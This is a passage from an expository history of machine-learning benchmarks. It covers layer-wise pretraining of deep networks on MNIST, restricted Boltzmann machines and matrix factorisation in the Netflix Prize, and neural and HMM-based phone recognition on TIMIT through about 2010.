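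Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer and left an error rate of 2.49%. Fine-tuning then halved it to 1.25%, and the whole process took about a week. Instead of backpropagation, fine-tuning used an "up-down" algorithm, which alternately adjusts the weights for generating images and the weights for recognising them. The best support vector machine under the same conditions had an error rate of 1.4%, and the best networks trained by backpropagation alone had 1.51% and 1.53%.

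These margins are small. The deep belief network made 125 errors and the support vector machine about 140, a difference of 15 digits with a standard error of about 16 if the results are independent. The deep belief network's lead over the better backpropagation network was 26 digits, or about 1.6 standard errors. Hinton and colleagues trained their network for six more weeks, during which its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. The result is good evidence that the method could train a network with three hidden layers to competitive accuracy, but weaker evidence for their claim that it beat the best rival methods.

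### Other ways to train one layer at a time

*Greedy layer-wise training of deep networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) replaced the RBMs with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. After training one autoencoder, the researcher keeps its hidden layer, discards the part that rebuilds the input, and trains the next autoencoder on the hidden layer's outputs. A later variant, the denoising autoencoder, has to restore an image from a version with some pixels set to zero, so it can't succeed by copying its input.

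The 2007 work also included training each new layer with labels. Glorot and Bengio recall that this gave better results than training the whole network at once from random weights. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from training one layer at a time, which does not require unsupervised learning.

### Optimisation or regularisation

Pretraining might help in two ways. It might aid optimisation, letting training reach a lower error on the training examples. Or it might act as a regulariser, keeping a network from fitting accidents of its training set and so lowering the test error without lowering the training error. In the 2007 study, the researchers limited the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it could not memorise the training set by itself. Pretrained networks then had lower training and test errors, which favoured the first explanation.

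Erhan and colleagues tested both explanations on a larger scale. They compared deep belief networks, stacks of denoising autoencoders and ordinary networks, each with one to five hidden layers. They trained them on MNIST, on 10-by-10-pixel images of triangles and squares, and on an unlimited supply of elastically distorted digits. For MNIST, they first tried many settings with ten sets of random starting weights each, then retrained the best settings with up to 400 more sets.

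On MNIST, the error rate of networks trained without pretraining rose beyond two hidden layers, their results varied more from run to run, and those with five hidden layers failed to learn. Pretrained networks had steadily lower error rates as hidden layers were added, up to four, but did worse with five.

They then checked whether pretraining helped only because it produced weights of a suitable size. They drew new random weights with the same spread in each layer as those of a pretrained network, and trained from there.

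| Hidden layers | Usual random weights | Random weights with pretrained spread | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% | 1.94% | 1.41% |
| 2 | 1.77% | 1.69% | 1.37% |

The spread alone gave no significant gain. But the table only covers networks with up to two hidden layers, and the effect of badly sized weights multiplies with every layer, so the spread could still have a large effect in deeper networks.

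Several other results suggested that pretraining acted as a regulariser. At the same training error, pretrained networks had lower test errors than ordinary ones. Pretraining made networks with small layers worse, as might be expected if it further restricted an already limited network. Erhan and colleagues also repeated the 20-unit experiment but let training run to the end, which the 2007 study had not done. This time the pretrained networks had higher training errors and lower test errors. Standard regularisers, which penalise large weights, gave much smaller gains.

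The results on the endless digits did not fit the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser. A regulariser should matter less as examples accumulate, since there are fewer chance patterns to fit. But after ten million examples the pretrained networks were still ahead, and they also did better on the examples they had trained on. The comparison was fair in that both kinds of network got ten million updates. The ordinary networks got all of theirs with labels, while the pretrained ones got 2.5 million without labels and 7.5 million with them. However, the comparison used only one set of starting weights for each model.

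Erhan and colleagues proposed an explanation for both findings. Early in training, small changes can lead the weights to quite different solutions. Later the weights are larger, and training can no longer move them out of the region they have entered. Pretraining selects that region, so its influence persists however many examples follow. To test this, they replaced one million of the ten million examples at a time and found that the earliest ones had an unusually strong effect on the trained network. If this explanation is right, a better starting point or training procedure might have the same effect as pretraining.

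### Deep networks without pretraining

Glorot and Bengio changed how the starting weights were set. Keeping the units' outputs at the same scale from layer to layer requires n·Var(w) = 1, where n is the number of units in the layer below. Keeping the error signal at the same scale as it passes back down requires the same equation, but with n as the number of units in the layer above. As a compromise, they set the variance to 2/(n_below + n_above) by drawing weights uniformly from the range ±√6/√(n_below + n_above). For layers of equal size, this makes the starting weights only √3, or about 1.7, times larger than before.

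They tested it on networks with five hidden layers. The table gives the networks' test errors on synthetic images of one or two overlapping shapes, on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Function f and starting weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
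| Tanh, new weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

The new weights removed over 40% of the errors on the shapes, but only 12 of 176 on MNIST, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. The resulting MNIST error rate of 1.64% is still well above the 1.37% of Erhan and colleagues' pretrained networks with two hidden layers. Glorot and Bengio claim only that keeping signals at a steady size eliminates "a good part" of the gap between pretrained and ordinary deep networks.

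Martens kept the random starting point and changed the training procedure. He argued that apparent poor local minima, where every small change makes the error worse, were mostly long narrow valleys in the error function. Suppose the error has a slope of 100 and a curvature of 100 in one direction, and a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.01 in another. The lowest point is one unit away in both. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent reaches it in one step in the steep direction, but its first step in the shallow direction is only 0.0001 units, and getting halfway takes about 6,900 steps. With a learning rate above 0.02, it overshoots by more at each step in the steep direction. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it moves one unit in both directions. When gradients vanish in the lower layers, the curvature there shrinks in a similar way, so the steps remain a reasonable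 size.

Hessian-free optimisation, the method Martens adapted, computes curvature along one direction at a time and combines many such directions into a single step. Each direction takes about as much computation as an extra gradient. This avoids computing the full table of curvatures, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Martens tested the method on three deep autoencoders that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had trained with pretraining in 2006, and reported better results starting from random weights.

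This is compatible with Erhan and colleagues' finding about classifiers. A deep autoencoder has to compress its input into a narrow middle layer, so the main difficulty is reducing the training error at all, and Martens reports that overfitting was serious in only one of his three tasks. Erhan and colleagues had noted that pretraining clearly helped optimisation in such autoencoders. Quite possibly, pretraining helped autoencoders mainly by making optimisation easier and digit classifiers mainly by regularising them.

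The result was still contested a year later. In a comment on the hunch.net post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, a researcher who was evidently Martens complained that a new paper had misinterpreted his work. He repeated that his method trained deep networks very successfully without pretraining.

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio used a simpler remedy, the rectified linear unit, which later appeared in the 2012 ImageNet network. The slope of its activation function f is 1 wherever the unit's total input is positive, so f does not shrink the error signal there. They reported that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without pretraining when labelled data were plentiful, though extra unlabelled data could still help. They presented this as a step towards closing the gap between networks with and without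 pretraining.

Sutskever and colleagues (2013) then showed that ordinary gradient descent could match Hessian-free optimisation with well-chosen random starting weights and carefully scheduled momentum. Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous weight change to each new one. Steps along a valley floor, where the slope keeps the same sign, build up to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, or 100 times for μ = 0.99. Steps across the valley go in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

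The plain network that set the MNIST record in 2010 needed a great deal of computation but none of these remedies. It was trained in a similar way to Erhan and colleagues' ordinary networks on distorted digits, but it was much larger.

### Whether pretraining was necessary

The case against pretraining is that if starting weights 1.7 times larger, a different function f or a longer training run could provide most of its benefit, researchers had spent several years on a complicated workaround for a simpler problem. The idea was also not entirely new in 2006. Schmidhuber traces it to his own work of 1991, in which he pretrained a stack of recurrent networks without labels.

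Defenders of pretraining can point to tasks with few labels. Hinton and colleagues observe that a label constrains a network only by the information needed to specify the label, whereas a model of images has to account for every pixel. A label for one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, so MNIST's 60,000 training labels carry about 200,000 bits, far fewer than the 1.7 million weights of the 2006 network. In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton say that pretraining turned out to be necessary only for small datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on ten million distorted digits, where pretraining's advantage did not shrink. The most likely explanation is that the networks without pretraining in that experiment had training problems that more data could not solve but the later papers did. After those fixes, pretraining still helped when labels were scarce, because it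 provided extra information.

Defenders also say that pretraining revived research on deep networks, and the papers that replaced it give this some support. Glorot and Bengio set out to explain why pretrained networks did so much better than ordinary ones, and Martens took both his test problems and his target scores from the pretraining literature. The first successful deep phone recogniser also used a deep belief network. The best counterexample is the MNIST record of 2010, which relied mainly on a fast graphics card. Opinion was still unsettled in 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues did not pretrain their ImageNet network but wrote that they expected pretraining to help.

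Some people also see the method as a forerunner of modern language models, which learn from unlabelled text before developers adapt them to particular tasks. The general idea is the same, but a language model learns to predict missing or following words, and backpropagation trains all its layers together. It also gains most of its abilities from the unlabelled text, which is vastly larger than any labelled set used afterwards. Pretraining for the 2006 network used the same digits as its later labelled training. This gave the network a better starting point but no additional examples, which may be why better starting weights and training procedures could replace so much of pretraining.

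### Effect on the neural curve

Pretraining barely changed the lowest error rates that neural networks reached on MNIST. Without pretrained networks, the 2006 record of 0.39% disappears, and the record goes directly from 0.4% in 2003 to 0.35% in 2010. Pretraining mattered more on the version of the task without image knowledge, where the best neural network result in 2006 would have been 1.51% instead of 1.25%.

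A temporary technique generally makes a gain arrive earlier. Suppose that deep networks without pretraining have a 20% error rate on some benchmark until 2010, when better starting weights reduce it to 15%, and that pretraining makes 15% possible in 2006. The lowest neural network error rate then falls to 15% in 2006 instead of 2010. Pretraining gives four years of better results, but it accounts for none of the difference between 2005 and 2011.

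The flat stretch in 2010 also hides a real advance, because researchers could now reach the same error rate with a simpler method that might be easier to apply to larger networks and datasets. If they scaled it up on a new benchmark two years later, the improvement there could look sudden even though the old curve had stayed flat.

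## Restricted Boltzmann machines in the Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

Restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) were also useful without further layers on top. In 2007, researchers at the University of Toronto used them in the Netflix Prize, a contest with over 50,000 participants, to predict how many stars people would give to films. The contest measured neural networks and other methods on the same data for almost three years.

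### The contest

Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, opened the contest in October 2006. It offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions were 10% more accurate than those of its own system, Cinematch, and it also offered progress prizes of $50,000. The training data held 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars, which 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. About 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Customers had rated about 200 films on average, but the most common number was 19.

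Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for customers with few ratings, and split them at random into three sets. It published the ratings in the probe set, which teams used to tune their systems, and withheld those in the quiz and test sets. Teams submitted predictions for both withheld sets without knowing which ratings belonged to which. A public leaderboard showed the error on the quiz set, while the error on the test set decided the prize.

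The measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE). For n ratings r and predictions r̂, it is

RMSE = √(Σ(r̂ − r)²/n).

Always predicting the average of 3.674 stars would give an RMSE of 1.129 on the quiz set. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9514, so the target was 0.8563. On the slightly harder test set, Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012).

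Chance affects these results much less than results on MNIST, because the quiz and test sets each held about 1.4 million ratings. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) estimate in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the random split between the two sets makes a system's quiz and test errors differ by about 0.0007.

### Matrix factorisation

The RBM's main rival was matrix factorisation, which contestants usually called SVD after a related technique for tables with no missing entries. Matrix factorisation usually starts from a baseline estimate of each rating. In an example from *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a customer called Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer, so the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9 stars.

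Matrix factorisation then adds a term for how well the film suits the customer. Each customer and each film has a short list of numbers, called factors, and the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If Joe's factors are 0.6 and −0.2 and the film's are 0.5 and 1.0, the extra term is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the prediction becomes 4.0. The factors start as small random numbers. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the known ratings, with a penalty on large factors to limit overfitting.

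### An RBM for ratings

An ordinary RBM needs a value for every visible unit, but most ratings are missing. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton, 2007) gave each customer a separate RBM, with visible units only for the films that customer rated. Each RBM has only one training example, but all the RBMs share weights, so if two customers rated the same film, their RBMs use the same weights between that film and the hidden units.

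Each visible unit can take five values, one for each number of stars. Let vᵢₖ be 1 if the customer gave film i k stars, and 0 otherwise. Then

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢₖ vᵢₖWᵢⱼₖ) and

p(vᵢₖ = 1 | h) = exp(bᵢₖ + Σⱼ hⱼWᵢⱼₖ) / Σₗ exp(bᵢₗ + Σⱼ hⱼWᵢⱼₗ).

Training uses contrastive divergence, as it does for digits, but reconstructs only the ratings the customer gave. To predict a new rating, the program computes the hidden units' probabilities from the customer's known ratings and puts them into the second formula in place of h. It then averages the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, with one hidden unit, all biases zero, and weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for one to five stars, the predicted rating is 3.75 if the hidden unit's probability is 0.8 and 3.20 if it is 0.2.

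A customer's choice of which films to rate is also informative. Netflix told contestants which customers had rated which films in the quiz and test sets, but not how many stars they gave. Someone who has rated *Rocky 5* probably watches a certain kind of film, whatever rating they gave it. A "conditional" RBM adds a weight from each rated film to each hidden unit, regardless of the number of stars, and this significantly improved the RBM's predictions. Matrix factorisation soon used the same information, which Töscher and colleagues call the biggest discovery of the contest's first year.

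With 100 hidden units, the basic model had about 9 million weights, and 500 units would have required 44 million. The Toronto group therefore borrowed the central idea of matrix factorisation and wrote the table of weights as the product of two smaller tables, which together had about 2.7 million entries.

The resulting model slightly outperformed matrix factorisation with 40 factors, and Salakhutdinov and colleagues thought more tuning could improve both models. They considered it more important that the two methods made different errors. A weighted average of several versions of each was well over 6% better than Cinematch, which means an RMSE below 0.8943.

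All these RBMs had a single hidden layer. The group also turned one into an autoencoder and fine-tuned it with backpropagation, but overfitting became a problem. The group still hoped deeper networks would help with ratings, as they had with digits.

### Why matrix factorisation moved ahead

By 2009 matrix factorisation was clearly the better single method. The table gives quiz errors from Koren's paper, except for the winning blend's error, which comes from *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Piotte and Chabbert, 2009).

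| System | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | |
| Best baseline, without individual tastes | 0.9278 | 2.5% |
| Best RBM known to Koren | 0.8928 | 6.2% |
| Best neighbourhood model | 0.8870 | 6.8% |
| Best matrix factorisation | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

A neighbourhood model predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films.

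Most of matrix factorisation's lead came from additions to the basic method. In *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender*, Jahrer and colleagues (2010) report an RMSE of about 0.90 for both RBMs and plain matrix factorisation, and 0.88 for an extended version of matrix factorisation. Töscher and colleagues tested such extensions one at a time with 50 factors. On the probe set, the RMSE fell from 0.9054 to 0.8974 when the model used information about which films each customer had rated, and to 0.8919 when each customer's average could vary from day to day. Further additions for time and rating habits lowered it to 0.8886. They remark that signals such as time are harder to add to an RBM.

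People found these signals by studying the data. One was the number of films a customer had rated on the same day. Koren suggests that people who rate many films at once are mostly recalling old ones, and tend to remember films they loved or like to name as bad examples. Adding this signal to the baseline reduced its RMSE from 0.9555 to 0.9278, which beat Cinematch without modelling anyone's individual taste. Koren also added effects for customers, days and the number of ratings per day to the visible units of his RBMs, which produced the 0.8928 in the table.

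### RBMs in the prize-winning blends

Bell, Koren and Volinsky won the 2007 progress prize as team BellKor by blending 107 sets of predictions. Netflix's announcement, reproduced in KDnuggets (2007), set the next target at 1% below the winners' error, or 9.34% better than Cinematch, which implies that the winners had improved on Cinematch by about 8.4%. According to the passage quoted in *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), combining three of their results gave an error of 0.8793, a 7.6% improvement, and combining eleven gave 8%. The other 96 therefore added less than half a percentage point. The winners advised others to look for substantially different methods instead of refining one.

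RBMs suited this strategy, especially when combined with neighbourhood models. A team could subtract an RBM's predictions from the known ratings and train a neighbourhood model on the differences. Töscher and colleagues say this worked very well in the contest's first year.

In 2009 BellKor joined the teams BigChaos and Pragmatic Theory to win the grand prize. Koren contributed seven new RBM results to their blend. Piotte and Chabbert, who formed Pragmatic Theory, used many more. One variant swapped the roles of customers and films, and another had weights that depended on the date. They also split an RBM's output into four sets of predictions, the probabilities that a rating was above one, two, three or four stars. These predicted the rating very poorly by themselves but worked well in the blend.

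Training a model until it overfit could still improve the blend. One of Koren's RBMs had an RMSE of 0.8928 after 90 passes through the data and 0.8949 after 140, when it had begun to overfit, and he included both versions. Töscher and colleagues stopped training each model when the blend was at its best, and found that this was often after the model had passed its own best point.

The RBMs' contribution to the winning score is hard to determine. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 sets of predictions were enough to reach a 10% improvement on the quiz set. The descriptions of three mention features from an RBM's hidden units, but eleven of the 18 were themselves blends, some with hundreds of inputs.

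The team also had to choose weights for the final blend without seeing the quiz ratings. For a set of predictions x and hidden ratings y, the calculation needs the sum Σxy, which equals

½(Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)²).

Contestants knew the mean and variance of the quiz ratings, which give the first sum apart from a constant that cancels out. They could calculate the second from their own predictions and the third from the leaderboard's error. This method risked overfitting to the quiz set. Töscher and colleagues estimated that a simple blend of 800 sets of predictions would score about 0.0007 better on the quiz set than on the test set, and they penalised large weights to reduce this. The winning entry had an RMSE of 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the leaderboard, was also 0.0011 worse on the test set, so overfitting probably explains little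 of the winning entry's gap.

### Why a weaker model can improve a blend

Netflix did not deploy the winning blend, but it did use the two main methods from the contest's first year. *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012) reports an RMSE of 0.8914 for matrix factorisation, 0.8990 for the RBM and 0.88 for a weighted average of the two. Although the RBM was the weaker model, adding it to matrix factorisation reduced the error by more than 0.01.

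The size of this gain depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Let e₁ and e₂ be their errors on the same rating, and let E₁ and E₂ be their RMSEs. The error of an equal-weight average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. Squaring this and averaging over all ratings gives

E² = (E₁² + E₂² + 2ρE₁E₂)/4,

where ρ is the average of e₁e₂ divided by E₁E₂. This is the correlation between the errors if neither model predicts too high or too low on average. Solving for ρ with Netflix's figures gives

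ρ = (4E² − E₁² − E₂²)/(2E₁E₂) = (3.0976 − 0.7946 − 0.8082)/1.6027 ≈ 0.93.

Because 0.88 is rounded, ρ could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.95. Assuming equal weights makes almost no difference. With ρ = 0.933, the best blend gives the RBM 44% of the weight and lowers the error only from 0.8800 to 0.8798.

So the two models' errors were nearly the same. This is plausible, because part of every error comes from the customer's mood or other influences that no model can predict from past ratings. An equal-weight average with the RBM beats matrix factorisation alone whenever ρ is below about 0.983, but with ρ = 1 its RMSE would be 0.8952, which is worse. If Netflix had instead added a second matrix factorisation model as accurate as the first, with a correlation of 0.99 between their errors, the average would have had an RMSE of 0.8892, a much smaller gain than the weaker RBM provided. Varied training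 images likewise helped committees of digit classifiers by making their errors less correlated.

### No lasting crossover

Restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) outperformed matrix factorisation in the Netflix Prize only briefly, if at all. The RBM was slightly ahead in 2007 in the Toronto group's own comparison but behind in Netflix's figures, and by 2009 matrix factorisation had a lead of 0.017. Murray (2016) says in *netflix prize* that RBMs did not beat tuned combinations of matrix factorisation models but made different mistakes.

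The record error fell from 0.9514 to about 0.871 in the first year, then by only about 0.016 over the next two. But *Improving regularized singular value decomposition for collaborative filtering* (Paterek, 2007) reported a 7.04% improvement from a combination built mainly on matrix factorisation and related methods, so RBMs cannot explain most of the early fall. It more likely happened because thousands of people began working on newly public data.

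Contestants also used neural networks to combine other models' predictions. From 2008, BigChaos did this with small networks trained with backpropagation. Their best such blend had a quiz RMSE of 0.8583, compared with 0.8589 for the best polynomial regression and 0.8592 for the best decision trees they list. Counting these networks would bring the neural curve much closer to the record, but most of their inputs were predictions from models that people had designed, so their results provide little evidence about learning features from raw data.

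The distinction between engineered and learned methods fits this case badly, because the RBM's main rival, matrix factorisation, also learned its features instead of using hand-designed ones. Koren and Bell, in *Collaborative Filtering*, describe its factors as "automatically inferred from user feedback". Matrix factorisation can even be drawn as a small network in which each customer and film selects a list of weights, though researchers did not usually call it a neural network. Human knowledge about dates and rating habits improved both methods.

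The contest also shows that a large dataset does not always favour neural networks. The Netflix training set had over 1,600 times as many examples as MNIST, but the ratings came from almost half a million people, many of whom had rated only a few films. The RBMs had just one hidden layer, so the result is weak evidence of how a deep network would have performed on the same data.

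## TIMIT phone recognition, 1989 to 2014

Speech recognition was a harder test for neural networks than predicting film ratings, because engineers had spent decades refining the standard method. The field's best-known small benchmark is TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences that researchers have used since 1989. The task is phone recognition, in which a system transcribes the sequence of speech sounds, called phones, without identifying the words.

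### The corpus and the error rate

TIMIT is named after Texas Instruments, which recorded the sentences, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which transcribed them. Each of 630 speakers from eight dialect regions of the United States read ten sentences, for a total of 5.4 hours of speech. In *Phone Recognition on the TIMIT Database* (2011), Lopes and Perdigão attribute TIMIT's popularity mainly to its labels, because experts marked every phone by hand and few other collections had such labels.

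Each speaker read ten sentences. Two of these were the same for all speakers, and researchers usually leave them out because they could bias the results. That leaves 3,696 training sentences from 462 speakers, about three hours of speech. The complete test set has 1,344 sentences from the other 168 speakers. The core test set has 192 of these sentences, from 24 speakers, and lasts less than ten minutes.

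To score a system, a program aligns its output with the correct transcript in the way that requires the fewest corrections. It then counts S substituted phones, D missing phones and I inserted phones. If the transcript has N phones, the phone error rate (PER) is

PER = (S + D + I)/N.

For example, the words "she had" contain the five phones sh, iy, hh, ae and d. If a system outputs sh, ih, ae, d and t, it has replaced iy with ih, missed hh and added t, so its error rate is 3/5, or 60%. Many papers report accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the error rate.

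The transcripts distinguish 61 phones, but most researchers score only 39 classes, following a scheme that Lee and Hon proposed in 1989. The scheme merges similar sounds, such as the "sh" in "she" and the "zh" in "azure". It also counts the brief closure of the mouth before a sound like b or t as silence, and it leaves out the glottal stop.

The core test set has roughly 7,000 phones. If they were independent, an error rate of 24% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The true figure is probably larger, because phones from the same speaker are not independent.

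### Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures

The standard system first cuts a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It then describes each frame using measurements that engineers designed, typically 39 numbers: 12 coefficients for the shape of the sound's spectrum, one value for its energy, and the rates at which these 13 values are changing and accelerating.

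A hidden Markov model (HMM) then treats each phone as a short chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its state or moves to the next one, with fixed probabilities. Each state s also has a distribution over the frames x it is likely to produce. In the standard system this is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x | s) = Σₘ cₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ),

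where cₘ is the weight of the m-th bell curve, μₘ its centre and Σₘ its spread. To recognise a sentence, a search procedure called the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path through the states. It works forwards through the frames. For each state it keeps only the best path that ends there, whose score is

δₜ(s) = maxᵣ [δₜ₋₁(r) · p(s | r)] · p(xₜ | s).

A simple language model gives the probability of moving from one phone to another. Stronger systems use triphones, which are separate models of a phone for each pair of neighbouring phones. Most triphones are rare, so these systems have to share states between similar ones.

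The HMM assumes that successive frames are independent once the state is known. This is unrealistic, since neighbouring frames even overlap. A neural network can replace the Gaussian mixtures and take many frames as input at once. It estimates p(s | x), the probability of each state given the sound, which Bayes' rule converts into what the search needs:

p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x)/p(s).

A speech recogniser that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model (HMM) is called a hybrid. People still design the HMM and often the network's input coefficients too. Most speech recognisers still used Gaussian mixtures when *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) described deep neural networks as an alternative.

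### Recurrent networks and their rivals, 1990 to 2008

Neural networks did well on TIMIT almost from the start. In *A Recurrent Error Propagation Network Speech Recognition System*, Robinson and Fallside (1990) trained a recurrent network to estimate which phone each frame belonged to. Its error rate was 30.2% on the complete test set. On the 160 sentences that Lee and Hon had used a year earlier, its error rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for their HMM.

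Robinson then combined a recurrent network with an HMM. In 1994 he reported error rates of 26.1% on the core set and 25.0% on the complete set, which his group called the best results it knew of. A triphone HMM from 1993 had come close, with an error rate of 26.6% on the core set.

The engineered methods took the lead in 1998, when Halberstadt and Glass reported 24.4% on the core set. They trained separate classifiers for groups of phones such as vowels, nasals and stops, and gave the classifiers different measurements of the sound. They got their best result by combining five of their eight classifiers.

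Over the next decade several groups tested neural networks on TIMIT, but most of these networks did no better than Robinson's had in 1994. Lopes and Perdigão list a 2003 system with an error rate of 24.2% on the complete test set without its core sentences, and two systems from 2007 with 25.8% and 27.8% on the complete set. Pinto, Yegnanarayana and colleagues (2007) stacked one network on another and reached 26.6%, leaving out silence.

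A lack of measurements therefore did not cause this flat stretch. It may partly reflect neglect of recurrent networks, the most promising kind. Sainath, Ramabhadran and Picheny note in *An Exploration of Large Vocabulary Tools for Small Vocabulary Phonetic Recognition* (2009) that these networks worked well on both small and large tasks, but that researchers had not pursued them much for large vocabularies because training took so much computation.

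Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, returned to recurrent networks. They used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997 in which hidden units contain memory cells. The content of a cell at time t is

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where gₜ is new information. The network computes fₜ and iₜ, called gates, which lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. When fₜ is close to 1, the error signal passes back through the cell almost unchanged, so it can survive many time steps. Two such layers read each sentence, one forwards and one backwards, because the sound of a phone also depends on what follows it.

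This system needed no HMM. At each frame the network outputs probabilities for 39 phones and a "blank". Merging repeats and then deleting blanks turns a sequence of these labels into a transcript, so both "s s blank iy" and "blank s iy iy" become "s iy". Training increases the total probability of all the label sequences that give the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where the phones begin and end.

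The network's error rate averaged 24.6% over ten training runs. The standard error was 0.20 points, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.6 points. Fernández and colleagues concluded that their network's performance was not significantly different from that of the best combined systems. After 14 years, the best neural network error rate on the core set had fallen by only 1.5 points.

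### The deep belief network of 2009

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), applied the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006 to speech. They kept the HMM and the usual 39 coefficients but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network, as follows:

1. The input was a window of 11 successive frames, or 429 numbers, covering about an eighth of a second.
2. The hidden layers usually had 2,048 units each. The group pretrained them as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, without labels.
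3. The output layer gave probabilities for 183 targets, the three HMM states of each of the 61 phones, for the frame in the middle of the window.
4. Backpropagation then trained the whole network on the labelled frames.
5. The network's probabilities went into a standard Viterbi search with a language model based on pairs of phones.

The researchers chose settings using a development set of recordings from 50 additional speakers. A second hidden layer reduced the error rate considerably. With four or more layers, the error rate on the core set stayed between 23% and 24%. Layer width hardly mattered. Networks with four hidden layers of 1,024, 2,048 or 3,072 units had error rates of 23.46%, 23.36% and 23.54%.

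The last stage before the output made a larger difference.

| Network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units, followed by | Core test error |
|---|---|
| the ordinary output layer | 23.9% |
| a fifth layer of 2,048 units | 23.73% |
| a fixed random code of 128 numbers | 23.36% |
| a fifth layer of 128 units | 23.0% |

The 128-unit layer is called a bottleneck. Mohamed and colleagues say it helps because it reduces the number of output weights, which pretraining does not cover. There are about 375,000 of these weights with 2,048 units below the output layer, but only about 23,000 with 128. A bottleneck also forces different phones to share features, which reduces overfitting.

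The best network had about 13.7 million weights, compared with 183,080 in the LSTM network of 2008. Overfitting was a serious risk because the training set had about 1.1 million frames. Training networks this large depended on a graphics card, on which the largest network took about five minutes for each pretraining pass through the data and 13 minutes for each pass of backpropagation.

The result of 23.0% was 1.4 points below the 24.4% of Halberstadt and Glass. This small gain is slightly overstated, because the group picked the network with the lowest error on the test set. Among the networks in the paper's tables, the one with the lowest error on the development set had a test error of 23.54%. But nearly every deep network in the paper had an error below 24.4%, so the improvement did not depend on which one the group picked.

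The paper does not show how much of the gain came from pretraining. In *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012) credit pretraining, the many hidden layers and the final training by backpropagation.

### Silences and better inputs, 2010

A difference in scoring made the 2009 gain look smaller than it was. Mohamed and colleagues removed the silences at the beginning and end of each sentence before scoring, while most other researchers left them in. Silences are easy to recognise, so removing them raises the error rate.

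In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010), Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reported an error rate for their best network of 21.7% with silences excluded from scoring and 20.5% with them included. If including silences made the same difference to the 2009 network, its error rate under the usual scoring would have been about 21.8%. Its gain over Halberstadt and Glass would then be about 2.6 points instead of 1.4, and the 2010 network's gain over it would be about 1.3 points instead of 2.5.

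The 2010 network also relied less on engineered features. An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine for sound treats the input values as independent once the hidden units are known, although neighbouring frequencies and frames usually have similar energies. Dahl and colleagues therefore added a second set of hidden units to the first layer. Each new unit represents a smoothness constraint and switches off when a sound, such as a sudden burst, strongly violates it. With this layer, the network no longer needed the hand-made rates of change and could use the energies in 39 frequency bands over 15 frames as its input.

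Given the same inputs, a network with the new first layer had an error rate of 22.3%, compared with 23.7% for one with an ordinary first layer. The group used the development set to choose its best system, which had eight hidden layers above the new one. Training a network with five such layers took almost 60 hours, more than half of them for the new first layer.

### Engineered systems after 2009

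Engineered systems also improved sharply in 2009. Sainath and colleagues at IBM applied the company's full procedure for large-vocabulary speech recognition to TIMIT. A triphone HMM with Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 25.6% on the core set. Discriminative training, which adjusts the model to separate the correct transcript from likely wrong ones, lowered this to 22.7%. Under the usual scoring, that is probably about a point worse than the result of the 2009 deep belief network, which had a simpler language model and no triphones.

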